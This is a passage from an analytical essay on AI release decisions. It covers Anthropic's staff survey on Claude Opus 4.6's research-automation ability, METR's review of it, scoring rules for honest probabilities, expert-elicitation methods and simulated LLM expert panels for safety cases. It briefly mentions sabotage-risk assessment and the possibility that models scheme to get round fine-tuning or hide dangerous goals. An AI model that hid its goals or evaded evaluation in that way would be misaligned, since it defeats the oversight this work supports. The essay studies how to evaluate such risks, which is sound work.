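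It should also publish the totals from before and after the follow-up. Anthropic did this in its system card, and outsiders could not have noticed the problem otherwise.

### Right conclusion, later evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it probably would have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original Risk Report. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was substantially automating any dangerous field of research. Anthropic also shared some non-public material, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found useful but not sufficient without the outside evidence.

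The people who approved the model in February couldn't have known how those later months of public use would turn out. METR's later agreement is good evidence that they reached the right answer, but it doesn't show that they had good grounds for it at the time. With a more dangerous model, waiting to see whether public use goes badly would mean accepting the harm that the approvers were supposed to prevent. METR limited its agreement to Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, and explicitly excluded Claude Mythos Preview, a later model.

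Two of METR's objections would apply even if the survey had been perfect. The first was about Anthropic's treatment of automated AI research as an early warning for other dangerous fields, such as cyberwarfare. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing the fields.

The second objection is to the survey question itself. Suppose an AI could write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results, while people still chose the direction of the research. Progress might accelerate dramatically, yet every respondent could truthfully answer that the AI was not a drop-in replacement for a researcher. METR therefore agreed that the model couldn't fully automate research, but was unsure whether that was enough to make the risk low.

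### From four researchers to sixteen

Anthropic had asked its staff a similar question before it released Claude Opus 4. The survey was new, and Anthropic warned that the method and thresholds would probably change. Most of the survey had changed by February 2026.

| | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the model completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher? | Could modest improvements make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months? |
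| Respondents | 4, after more than two hours of deliberate testing | 16, including people from general research and infrastructure |
| Rule for ruling the capability out | Fewer than half answer "yes", and the median productivity boost is below 3× | None set in advance |
| Result | 0 of 4 | 5 of 16 at first, reported as 0 of 16 after follow-up |
| Score on scaled-down research tasks (limit 0.6) | 0.355 | 0.612 |
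| Role of the survey | One of several tests | Main evidence |

In 2025, little depended on the survey, because the model had also scored far below the limit on the research tasks. Four people are too few to show much. Even if half the staff thought the model could do the job, a random sample of four would include none of them one time in 16. Nine months later, the research tasks no longer provided that evidence, and the conclusion depended mostly on the survey.

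Earlier surveys had focused on heavy users of Claude. Anthropic worried that these people might do work that was unusually easy to automate, so it included others in the survey for Opus 4.6, but acknowledged that people who have seldom used a model can hardly have an informed opinion of it. The four researchers in 2025 had at least spent time testing the model on their own work and kept notes.

Because the respondents changed, their answers don't form a trend. The median respondent in 2026 thought the model made them twice as productive, and estimates ranged from a 30% to a 700% gain. Anthropic described these figures as more modest than those from the surveys of heavy users. The difference is weak evidence that the model was less useful than its predecessors, since a broader group would probably have given lower figures for those too.

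The rule that Anthropic used in 2025, and in a similar form for Claude Opus 4.5, was much too lenient. Anthropic could rule out that a model could fully automate a junior researcher even if nearly half of the respondents believed it could. When a quarter of the people who know both the job and the model think the model can do the job, there is reason to suspect that it can. In the original answers about Opus 4.6, five out of 16 respondents gave an alarming answer and the median boost was 2×, which would have passed the rule easily.

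How worrying a minority should be depends on how often people say "yes" by mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an approver starts with a 10% belief that a model has crossed the threshold. If it has, each respondent has a 50% chance of saying so. If it hasn't, each has some smaller chance of wrongly saying that it has. Bayes' rule then gives the approver's new belief after a survey of 16 people:

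| "Yes" answers out of 16 | If 5% say "yes" by mistake | If 20% say "yes" by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 1.5% |
| 7 | Over 99% | 50% |

Four "yes" answers should more than triple the approver's concern if the question was clear. If it was confusing, four are reassuring, because about three mistaken "yes" answers would be normal and about eight "yes" answers would be expected if the model were truly capable. Seven out of 16 would be alarming in either case, but would still have satisfied the first half of Anthropic's rule. The calculation assumes that respondents answer independently. Colleagues who share anecdotes about the same model do not, so real answers should change an approver's level of concern less than the calculation suggests.

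Anthropic says that mistaken alarms about Opus 4.6 were common. That makes the five original answers less worrying, but it also means a real problem would have been hard to detect with the survey. The minority's answers would have been stronger evidence if the question had been clearer.

Anthropic set no threshold in advance for Opus 4.6, expecting only that a model over the line would receive "many" positive answers. This avoided the old rule's leniency, but the company had to decide what five positive answers meant after seeing them. People have more room to reach the answer they prefer when the standard isn't fixed beforehand. The decision became easy after the follow-up, when the five positive answers fell to none. Nothing in the record shows that anyone at Anthropic adjusted a belief to get the launch approved, but a survey with no comparison group couldn't establish whether anyone did.

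### Relying less on the answer

Anthropic had already tried to make this judgement matter less. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on sabotage risks for every later frontier model with greater capabilities. Each report would meet the standard that its policy required above the threshold, whether or not the model had crossed it. The aim was "not to rely on difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities" for compliance. (In a later version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company restored the word "frontier", which it had left out when it first repeated the promise.)

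Making the company write the report however the staff answer is a sensible way to deal with a possible bias. A low estimate of the model then saves the company less work, so anyone who wants the launch to go ahead has less reason to give one. An honest mistake about the threshold also does less damage.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* still depends partly on people's judgments about the model's competence. It argues that Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have dangerous goals, but also that the model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals and has limited ability to carry out complex long-term plans.

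The report also covers only harm that results largely from the model's own actions. An obedient model could still be dangerous if it sped up research so much that one government or company gained sudden power over others. Anthropic addressed that danger in its Risk Report, where it still relied mainly on the 16 members of staff. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's next risk report, which covers events up to 15 July 2026, again assesses automated AI research.

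In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic said that it might build longer and harder tests, but that evaluations might also have to rely more on expert judgement, as they already do for biological weapons. At the same time, it wants fewer of its obligations to depend on what people think a model can do.

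## How can one person be asked for an honest probability?

A release officer who wants a model launched can understate its chance of completing a certain cyberattack in two ways. She may lie, writing 10% when she privately thinks the chance is 30%. Or she may honestly report 10% because her desire to launch influenced how she read the evidence and led her to believe that number.

Lying and self-deception need different remedies. Paying for accuracy can discourage lying by reducing what a liar can expect to earn, but an officer who has convinced herself that the probability is 10% will report 10% and expect to be paid well for it.

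### Why squared errors reward honesty

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which people maximise their expected payment by stating the probability they believe. *Fooling Yourself* (2026), an experiment on how narratives shape beliefs, used a common one. Participants moved a slider to show which of two options they thought was correct, and earned

100 × [1 − (v − r)²]

points, where r is the stated probability of the second option, and v is 1 if that option is correct and 0 if it isn't. A hundred points were worth €1. This is the quadratic rule, also known as the Brier rule after the meteorologist who scored weather forecasts by their squared error.

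Suppose the grants officer from the earlier example believes there is a probability p that a model will meet her foundation's standard. If she states r, her squared error will be (1 − r)² with probability p and r² with probability 1 − p. On average, she expects an error of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

She can't change p(1 − p), which reflects her uncertainty about the result. The other term is zero if she states exactly what she believes, and positive otherwise. If p is 0.30, she expects 79 points for writing 0.30, 78 for writing 0.40 and 75 for writing 0.50.

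The error has to be squared because a penalty proportional to the error would reward her for exaggerating. Under that penalty, she would expect 58 points for honestly reporting 0.30 and 70 for reporting 0.

### What happens when she also wants a particular answer

The officer may care about more than her score. A higher number could persuade her manager to let her delegate the work. Let k be the weight of the score, which was 100 above, and let b be her gain for each unit of stated confidence. She now chooses r to maximise

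br − k(r − p)²

A small increase in r gains her b and costs her 2k(r − p) per unit. She stops where these are equal, which gives

r = p + b/(2k)

With p = 0.30, b = 20 and k = 100, she reports 0.40. The exaggeration lowers her expected score by 1 point but gains her 2 points' worth of what she wants. The formula resembles the one in the earlier model of a convenient belief, but here she still knows her real estimate is 0.30.

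For a release officer making an inability claim, b is negative. If she thinks there is a 30% chance the model can complete the attack, she reports 20% when b is −20 and 0% when b is −60. When b is −1,000, she would report 0% even if she were certain the model could do it.

A developer could give the score more weight, but the sums required soon become absurd. Suppose the officer would gain $100,000 in bonuses and career prospects by moving her answer from 100% to 0%. The developer would need to put $500,000 on the score to keep her report within ten percentage points of her belief, and $5 million to keep it within one point.

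In practice, approval is more likely to depend on a cut-off. If the developer launches only when the officer puts the chance that the model can complete the attack below 20%, an officer who believes it is 30% can report just under 20% and lose about 1 point out of 100. An officer who is certain that the model can complete the attack would lose about 64 points by reporting the same figure. If the launch is worth more than 64 points to an officer, the score won't stop her from lying, whatever she believes.

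Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, analysed this problem with the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony indoors if rain is likely, and a weather forecaster whose relative owns the banquet hall. The mayor can restore the forecaster's incentive to be honest by subtracting from her score whatever she gains from his decision, but he must know how much that is. If he knows each possible gain only to within a range of width δ, she may still profit from lying, but by no more than 2δ.

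A developer could apply the same idea by paying release staff the same bonus whether or not the model launches. That would remove one motive to misreport, but staff may also own shares in the company or want people to use a model they spent a year building. Boutilier's analysis suggests asking people who have little stake in the decision, or whose interests match those of the decision-maker. For a risky launch, people with little stake may be easier to find outside the product team.

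Another weakness of the quadratic rule is that it gives an officer little reason to distinguish between small probabilities. If she believes 1% and writes 0.1%, her expected loss is less than one-hundredth of what it would be if she believed 30% and wrote 40%. For a catastrophic risk, the difference between 1% and 0.1% could decide whether a launch is acceptable. The logarithmic rule, another proper rule, bases her reward on the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. Under that rule, the expected loss from writing 0.1% instead of 1% is about two-thirds of the loss from writing 40% instead of 30%. But if she writes 0% and the event happens, the penalty is infinite, so no employer could apply the rule in full.

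### Paying with a chance of a prize

The quadratic rule also assumes that people care only about their average payment. Many prefer a guaranteed amount to a gamble, and they can get one by writing 50%, which pays 75 points whatever happens.

Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, give a method that in theory elicits an honest probability by paying with a chance of a fixed prize. In the quadratic version, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the person wins the prize if the squared error of her stated probability is smaller than that number. A smaller squared error gives her a better chance of winning, so if she wants the best chance of the prize, she should report what she believes, however much she dislikes risk.

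Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people do. They told students the probability that a computer would select a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked for that probability back, with an $8 prize at stake. There was nothing to work out, so the researchers knew what an honest answer was. When the chance of red was 80%, the students faced these odds:

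| Stated chance of red | Chance of prize if red | Chance of prize if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Everyone was told that accurate reporting gave the best chance of winning. Among students who also saw the odds for each possible answer, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% among those who didn't. With a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning, 32.5% of reports were false, but the drop from 41.5% could have been due to chance.

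Students who saw the odds tended to move their answers towards 50%. This is tempting because, as the table shows, moving from 80% to 70% raises the chance of winning in the unlucky case from 36% to 51% and lowers the overall chance by only one percentage point. One student explained that staying near 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up.

In another group, students didn't see the odds beforehand but learned after each round what chance their answers had earned them. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the data and confirmed the pull towards the middle.

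An organisation that uses this rule should therefore tell staff that honesty is their best strategy and offer the formula to anyone who asks. Only one of the 60 students who didn't see the odds asked for the details. Release staff would probably be more curious, especially if the sums were large, and might work out the odds themselves.

It isn't clear that complex payment methods are worth using. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which paid methods worked better than unpaid questions. But *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which complex paid methods didn't always produce better data than simply asking.

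### Can payment change the belief itself?

If someone holds a belief because it is convenient, even a perfect scoring rule would only reveal that belief. The prospect of payment could improve the belief by making the person think harder or look at unwelcome evidence, and experiments have found that this happens in some settings.

Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, gave students an intelligence test and asked how likely they were to rank in the top half of a group of ten. He then told each student whether they had beaten three randomly chosen members of the group, and later asked for the probability again, using a quadratic scoring rule. The working paper, Zimmermann (2019), reports that students who received bad news lowered their estimates by about 14 percentage points when asked again the same day, but by only 4 points when asked a month later. The effect of good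 news didn't fade in this way.

Telling students in advance that they would estimate their rank again, and that accuracy would affect their earnings, largely kept their estimates from recovering after bad news. A month after the bad news, their estimates were still about 16 points lower. Of the students who had received bad news, half recalled it correctly when offered €2 for doing so, and 77% did when offered €50.

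The groups with the announcement and the larger reward took part more than a year after the groups they were compared with, so participants weren't randomly assigned between them. But the effects are large, and the announcement would be easy to copy. When release staff receive a worrying test result, a developer could tell them that it will ask about the same risk again in a month.

Paying people more for accurate answers doesn't help when they have no way to find out more. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,714 people had to identify patterns on a screen. One type of pattern could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. Participants identified that type less accurately, even though their answers didn't affect whether the shock or loss occurred, and the bias was stronger when the patterns were more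 ambiguous.

The researchers then raised the bonus for a correct answer by up to 200 times. In the first three experiments, participants took longer and said they concentrated harder, but they were no more accurate and no less biased. In the fourth, participants could gather more information by looking for longer, and a higher bonus reduced wishful thinking among those who put in more effort and became more accurate.

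Payment may have failed in some of the earlier studies that Engelmann and colleagues list because participants could do little to find the right answer. For example, offering football fans up to $50 for accuracy didn't correct their optimism about their own team, but fans have few ways to learn the result before the match. If so, payment is more likely to help a release officer who can read transcripts or order another test than one who must answer from memory by the end of a meeting.

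Payment also does little to prevent mistakes that people have no motive to make. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that commonly mislead people, and offered them no payment, ordinary payment or very high payment. Very high payment made students take 40% longer but improved their answers very little, if at all.

Researchers have also paid people for their beliefs about AI. Economists and machine-learning experts in METR's 2025 trial badly overestimated the time AI would save, despite being offered money. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a study of AI advice on detecting lies, participants estimated how many of the AI's five guesses were correct. The researchers used a flat fee for most of the study, but added a version that paid $1.50 for the exact number and nothing otherwise. This prize rewards people for naming the number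 they think most likely, but doesn't show how sure they are. To learn whether payment reduces self-serving beliefs about AI, an experiment would have to vary both the payment and people's motive for holding those beliefs.

### Questions that never resolve

A scoring rule compares a stated probability with the actual outcome, but the main question in Anthropic's survey was unlikely ever to be resolved. Other questions are resolved only if the decision goes one way. For example, if an officer's warning stops a launch, she never learns whether attackers would have used the model. Boutilier's method assumes that the outcome becomes known whatever the decision-maker does.

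People may also find it easier to hold a convenient belief if they don't expect anyone to contradict it. Drobner (2022) reported that students interpreted news about their intelligence-test rank optimistically when they didn't expect to learn the truth, but neutrally when they did. Batmanov and Grigoryeva reproduced all of the study's tables and figures from its data.

One solution is to resolve a random sample of the questions. A developer could ask staff about ten capabilities, then choose one by lottery and pay a team to spend a month trying to get the model to demonstrate it. Staff wouldn't know which answer would be scored, so honesty would still maximise their expected score on each. But each answer would count for only a tenth as much in expectation. In the earlier example with b = 20 and k = 100, the officer, who believes 0.30, would now report 1 instead of 0.40. The developer would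 have to make the score ten times as large to bring the report back to 0.40.

Another solution is to score people against each other, as in the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how others will answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of staff say a model can do a job, but the staff had predicted that 20% would. A "yes" then scores ln(30/20), or 0.41, and a "no" scores ln(70/80), or −0.13. Respondents also score higher for predicting the others' answers accurately.

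The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who has seen the model do the job has reason to expect that others have too, so she will tend to predict more "yes" answers than a sceptic does. She should therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the whole group predicts, and she can do best by saying what she thinks. Prelec proved that honesty is the best response when the others are honest, the group is large, and its members reason in similar ways from their different experiences.

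A survey of about 2,000 psychologists by John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) offers some practical support. Respondents admitted to more questionable research practices when donations to charity depended on their truth-serum scores. But they were reporting what they had done, whereas release staff are estimating something that none of them knows, and the truth serum doesn't test whether their estimates are right. If everyone sincerely holds the same convenient belief, it rewards them for reporting it. A strong interest in the launch can also outweigh the score, as it can with the quadratic rule.

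An organisation shouldn't replace such a formula with a reward for seeming honest. In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, Thaler (2021) paid social media users when others perceived their messages as truthful, and the payment made the messages less truthful. It gave senders a reason to tell recipients what the recipients already wanted to believe. A release officer whose bonus depends on whether her colleagues find her estimate credible would have a similar reason.

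### Changing the question instead of the payment

Organisations can also change when and how they ask for a probability. Most of the best-known evidence for these methods comes from other fields and concerns sincere bias more than lying.

**It helps to ask people before they know which answer they want.** Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) had pairs of people read the same case file and then negotiate over a legal claim. Of the pairs who learned their sides before reading the file, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them afterwards. People who already had a side seem to have interpreted the evidence in that side's favour, and the two sides' estimates of what a judge would award were further apart.

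Release staff can't forget that they would like a model to be bad at hacking, but a developer could ask them to grade transcripts without saying which model produced them or whether that model is a candidate for release. It could also have someone outside the team set the approval cut-off and keep it secret until the estimates are in. Boutilier shows that hiding the decision rule reduces the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it, because people can still guess the cut-off. Setting the cut-off in advance also stops managers from choosing one to fit the answers.

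**Recording forecasts before the results arrive** keeps hindsight from distorting them and makes it possible to check someone's calibration. Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) asked students to forecast what would happen on President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow, and later asked them to remember their forecasts. The students tended to recall giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

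METR had the developers in its 2025 trial of AI tools write down forecasts, but that alone didn't stop them from misjudging afterwards how much time AI had saved.

Staff could also write down how they would respond to each possible test result. An officer might commit to raising her estimate from 10% to 40% if the model completes more than five of 20 tasks. If it completes eight and she stays at 10%, she has to explain why. Staff may need help giving consistent answers, because many answers to similar questions were unusable in the earlier belief-updating experiment with an AI assistant.

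**People can be asked why they might be wrong.** Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that people were better calibrated on general-knowledge questions when they first wrote down reasons why their chosen answer might be wrong. Writing reasons in its favour made little difference. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) asked people with strong views on the death penalty to evaluate research on it. Asking them whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite reduced their bias, but telling them to be unbiased didn't.

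This second prompt works well for claims that a model can't do something. When a model fails a test, release staff could ask themselves whether they would have trusted the same test if the model had passed. If a pass would have made them look for a flaw in the scoring, they should look for one after a failure too.

*Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) gives a further reason to keep a rival explanation in mind. The researchers gave participants a financial interest in one of the possible answers. Some participants adopted whichever explanation best fitted the data, while others combined the explanations as Bayes' rule prescribes. The financial interest shifted the first group's stated beliefs by 6.5 percentage points more than the second group's. The researchers didn't assign people to these groups, so the result doesn't show that prompting the first group to consider a rival explanation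 would make them less biased.

None of these experiments asked about AI. The prompts also depend on effort, so they are more useful to someone who wants to be right than to an officer determined to launch, who can write down a weak objection and dismiss it.

**It helps to let people state any probability.** An honest person can give a misleading answer when the options are broad categories, such as "unlikely" in Anthropic's survey. Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded nearly 900,000 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament into a few broad categories. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

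For severe risks, the scale should leave room to distinguish 0.1%, 1% and 10%, which are very close together on an ordinary slider. Several of the AI experiments described earlier used percentages. Percentages distinguish an estimate of 45% from one of 1%, so later results can count against the person who chose the wrong one, but they don't make anyone more honest or less biased.

### Rewriting a question

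Suppose a developer sends this question to its release staff a few days before a launch:

> Now that safety testing is almost complete, do you agree that the model is unlikely to be capable of serious cyberattacks? (Yes / No)

The opening tells staff that the launch is close, and the wording suggests the answer. They must decide for themselves what "serious" and "capable" mean, and whether "unlikely" means 40% or 1%. No result could show that a "yes" was wrong. A better version would go out before testing begins:

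> From Monday, an outside team will give this version of the model ten attempts at each of the five attached network-intrusion tasks. In each attempt, the model will have the attached tools, up to eight hours and no human help. What is the probability that it completes at least one task? Before you answer, please write down the strongest reasons why your number might be too low and why it might be too high. Then enter any number from 0% to 100%. Decimals are fine.

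Staff can still guess that a low probability helps the launch, but they now have to commit to a number a few days before the outside team reports. The developer can then score each answer and, over several releases, compare each person's forecasts with the results. It should also ask how many hours each person has used the model, to see whether inexperienced staff are the most confident.

The new question is narrower than the old one. A model that fails five tasks in a week might still help an attacker who has better tools and more time, which is the judgement the safety case needs. The developer should ask about that separately:

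> If the model completes none of the five tasks, what is the probability that a team of three security specialists could get it to complete at least one within another month, by improving its tools but without solving any part of any task themselves?

To score these answers, the developer could use a lottery to choose some of the models that fail, and give a team the month to try. It should run the lottery whether or not the launch has been approved, so that nobody can avoid being scored by giving an answer that changes the decision.

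## How do separate judgements become confidence in a safety case?

Suppose a developer sends the rewritten question about network intrusion to five of its release staff. They put the chance that the model completes at least one task at 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The average is 21% and the median is 10%. If the developer launches only when the figure is below 20%, it would launch using the median but not the average. Anyone who chooses between the two after seeing the answers can pick whichever gives the result they want.

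The person who said 60% may have misread the question, or may be the only one of the five who has watched the model break into a similar network. Nobody can tell which from the numbers alone, so most methods for combining experts' judgements have the experts exchange reasons as well as numbers. Even then, the developer has an estimate for only one leaf claim. Someone still has to combine the estimates for all the leaf claims into confidence in the whole safety case, and combining them can turn a bias too small to notice in one estimate into a large one.

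### Combining the experts

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Each expert separately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator sends everyone a summary without names, including the arguments for outlying answers, and the experts revise their estimates. They repeat this until they roughly agree or the planned rounds run out. In the example, everyone would read the case for 60% without knowing who made it, so a junior engineer could disagree with the head of product at no risk to herself. But the experts also see where the group stands, and some may move towards it just to fit in, so their final agreement is not evidence that they are right.

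Delphi is slow. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round study typically takes three to four months. They also mention a risk assessment of five American nuclear plants in which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi method in which the experts talk to each other. Each expert first gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. After a discussion, they answer again privately, and the facilitator combines the second answers mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the four-part question because this format is meant to reduce overconfidence.

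The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, aims for a single agreed answer. The experts write down their judgements privately, discuss them with a facilitator, and then agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. Imagining this observer is useful when the experts are release staff, because the observer has no financial stake in the launch. However, the staff still decide what the observer would believe, so their own stake can bias the answer.

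Roger Cooke's "classical model" instead weights experts by how well they do on a test. Alongside the real questions, they answer "seed" questions whose answers the facilitator knows and they don't. For each quantity, an expert gives three values: a low one that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over 20 seed questions, the truth should fall below her low value about once, between her low and middle values about nine times, between her middle and high values about nine times, and above her high value about once. Cooke gives more weight to experts whose results fit this pattern and whose ranges are narrow, and no weight to those whose results fit it too badly. If the person who said 60% earned half the total weight and the other four shared the rest equally,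 the combined estimate would be 36%.

Colson and Cooke (2017) compared performance weighting with simple averaging in 33 studies. Performance weighting did better in 32 of them when they used the same seed questions to set the weights and judge the result, but that test favours the method. When they set the weights on 80% of the questions and judged the result on the rest, it did better in 26, on a measure that combines statistical accuracy with narrowness. Its advantage came from narrower ranges. Simple averaging did better on statistical accuracy alone, which matters for a safety case because a range that is too narrow hides risk.

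Clemen (2008) tested performance weighting by leaving out one seed question at a time and found no reliable advantage. Supporters of Cooke's method replied that this test is unfair, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight, and the test then scores the group on that same question.

Weighting experts by their accuracy on seed questions can also fail when they have a stake in the answer. A release officer might answer seed questions about last year's models accurately, because nothing depends on her answers, and still bias her estimate in favour of the model she wants to launch. Her accuracy on the seed questions would then give extra weight to a biased estimate.

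### Fifty experts from one model

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried using language models as the experts. They used the cyber inability argument by Goemans and colleagues, part of which concerns novel kinds of attack. Nobody can test a model on an attack that hasn't been thought of, so the argument relies on the developer noticing such an attack and reacting in time. In a hypothetical version, one leaf claim is that the developer would take the model offline within a day of the safety claim becoming false. Assigning a probability to that claim requires forecasting what executives would do when a shutdown costs them money.

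The researchers had no access to human experts and no time to recruit them, so they ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them 40 different roles, such as a macroeconomist or a policy analyst. Each copy gave a probability, read a summary of the group's answers and answered again, for up to five rounds. The process stopped early if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final estimate was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed less between rounds.

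To validate the method, they tested it on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all dated after the model's training data ended and since resolved. The simulated panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, although the humans could have drawn on over six months more news. But the panel gave less extreme probabilities, so it may have been well calibrated in the same unhelpful way as the officer who gave every application an 85% chance.

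Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely it was that each of eight defeaters would be sustained. The panel put seven of them between 62% and 73%, including 66% for the doubt that evaluators may bias their tasks under pressure. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme to get round fine-tuning. Over ten runs, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 percentage points. The researchers see this consistency as an advantage of the method, since a regulator could rerun the procedure to check the developer's number.

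Reproducible answers can still be wrong, because the same error can recur each time. The weighting rule is also flawed because it favours copies whose answers don't change, including any that should have changed in response to a good argument, whereas Cooke's method gives weight to experts who have been right.

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels on a task closer to judging AI competence. They hid one AI system's score on a hacking benchmark and asked five simulated experts to estimate it from the other systems' scores. Across three benchmarks, panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 points on average, while guessing the mean of the other systems' scores was off by 12 to 20. The panels did far worse when the researchers hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, so the panels had been using knowledge about the systems.

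Two results should worry anyone who wants to use such a panel for a release decision. The experts' ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, though Lorenz and Fritz say these ranges shouldn't be read as calibrated intervals. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden system was better than every system the panel had seen, which is the situation a developer faces when deciding whether to release its strongest model.

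Giving one model many roles adds little diversity. On a set of ransomware questions, different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while the same role on different models differed by 4.8. After the simulated experts saw the group's feedback, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models shrank only to 4.4. Agreement among fifty copies of one model is therefore closer to one expert's judgement than to agreement among fifty experts. A developer would do better to use several models and check how far they disagree before any discussion.

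Simulated panels also create a new opportunity for bias, because they are cheap and quick to rerun. A developer can't reconvene nine human specialists every time their answer is inconvenient, but it could run a simulated panel twenty times in a morning, with different models and prompts, and keep the most reassuring result. The developer should therefore choose the models, prompts and number of runs beforehand, and report every run.

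### Narrow questions about cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack. It estimates the expected yearly damage from each kind by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. It splits the chance of success into the steps of an attack, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it.

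The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine of them worked through one of the nine models, a ransomware attack on a small company. They started from figures for attackers without AI and estimated how each figure would change if the attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. With ten quantities and five levels of difficulty, each specialist could make up to 50 estimates in each of two rounds. Between the rounds, the specialists discussed their reasons in an online workshop run by people with strong forecasting records.

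The modellers preferred narrow questions because the specialists found them easier to reason about and groups agreed on the answers more easily. Splitting up the risk also shows where it comes from, so defenders can see which step to strengthen. Murray and colleagues hope that publishing the numbers will let critics say exactly which one they dispute.

Specialists' agreement on the narrow questions can hide disagreement about the total damage, which is the answer that matters. If they accept every step but dispute the total, they must disagree with how the modellers combined the steps. For example, successful attacks might attract more attackers or push companies to improve their defences, and a formula that treats the factors as independent would miss both effects. A sensible check is to also ask the specialists to estimate the total directly, and to investigate if their estimate is far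 from the calculated total.

Even narrow questions can be misread. The briefing for the ransomware model listed the share of victims who pay (30%) and the amount those victims pay ($550,000). When Lorenz and Fritz gave the same questions to simulated panels, four of the five experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, although the question was about the $550,000. Clear wording fixed the problem, and the GPT-5.1 panel then stayed within 6% of the human median. The researchers found the mistake because they could read the panel's reasoning, which is a good argument for recording the reasons behind every estimate, human or simulated.

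Murray and colleagues also tried simulated experts, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps grow when the estimates are multiplied together. If a panel's estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack are each half as high, its estimate of the total risk is an eighth as high. In the full ransomware model, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. Nobody knows which was closer to the truth, but a developer that wants to launch has a reason to prefer the simulated panel, because it gives the lower estimate.

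The human estimates had problems too. One specialist's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the specialist ignored the starting value. Murray and colleagues also checked whether people far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. Some did and some hardly did, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.8. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

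### How small doubts add up

Once each leaf claim has a probability, a safety team can calculate its confidence in the claims above. Barrett and colleagues illustrate this with a small part of the cyber argument. The claim is that the developer would detect a novel attack and take the model offline within seven days. It rests on seven components:

- three pieces of evidence, that detection takes at most one day, revising the safety case five, and shutting down one;
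- three side-claims, one for each piece of evidence, about whether that evidence can be relied on;
- one side-claim that the three activities follow each other without delay.

All seven have to hold. If they are independent, the product rule multiplies their probabilities:

P(claim) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the chances that each component is false and subtracts the total from 1:

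P(claim) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)]

This gives a minimum. The doubts can't cover more than their sum, and they cover less if two of them can be true at once, because the sum then counts the overlap twice. The minimum is exact when no two components can fail together. (Barrett and colleagues write that it is exact when the doubts are independent, which is a slip, since independent doubts sometimes coincide.)

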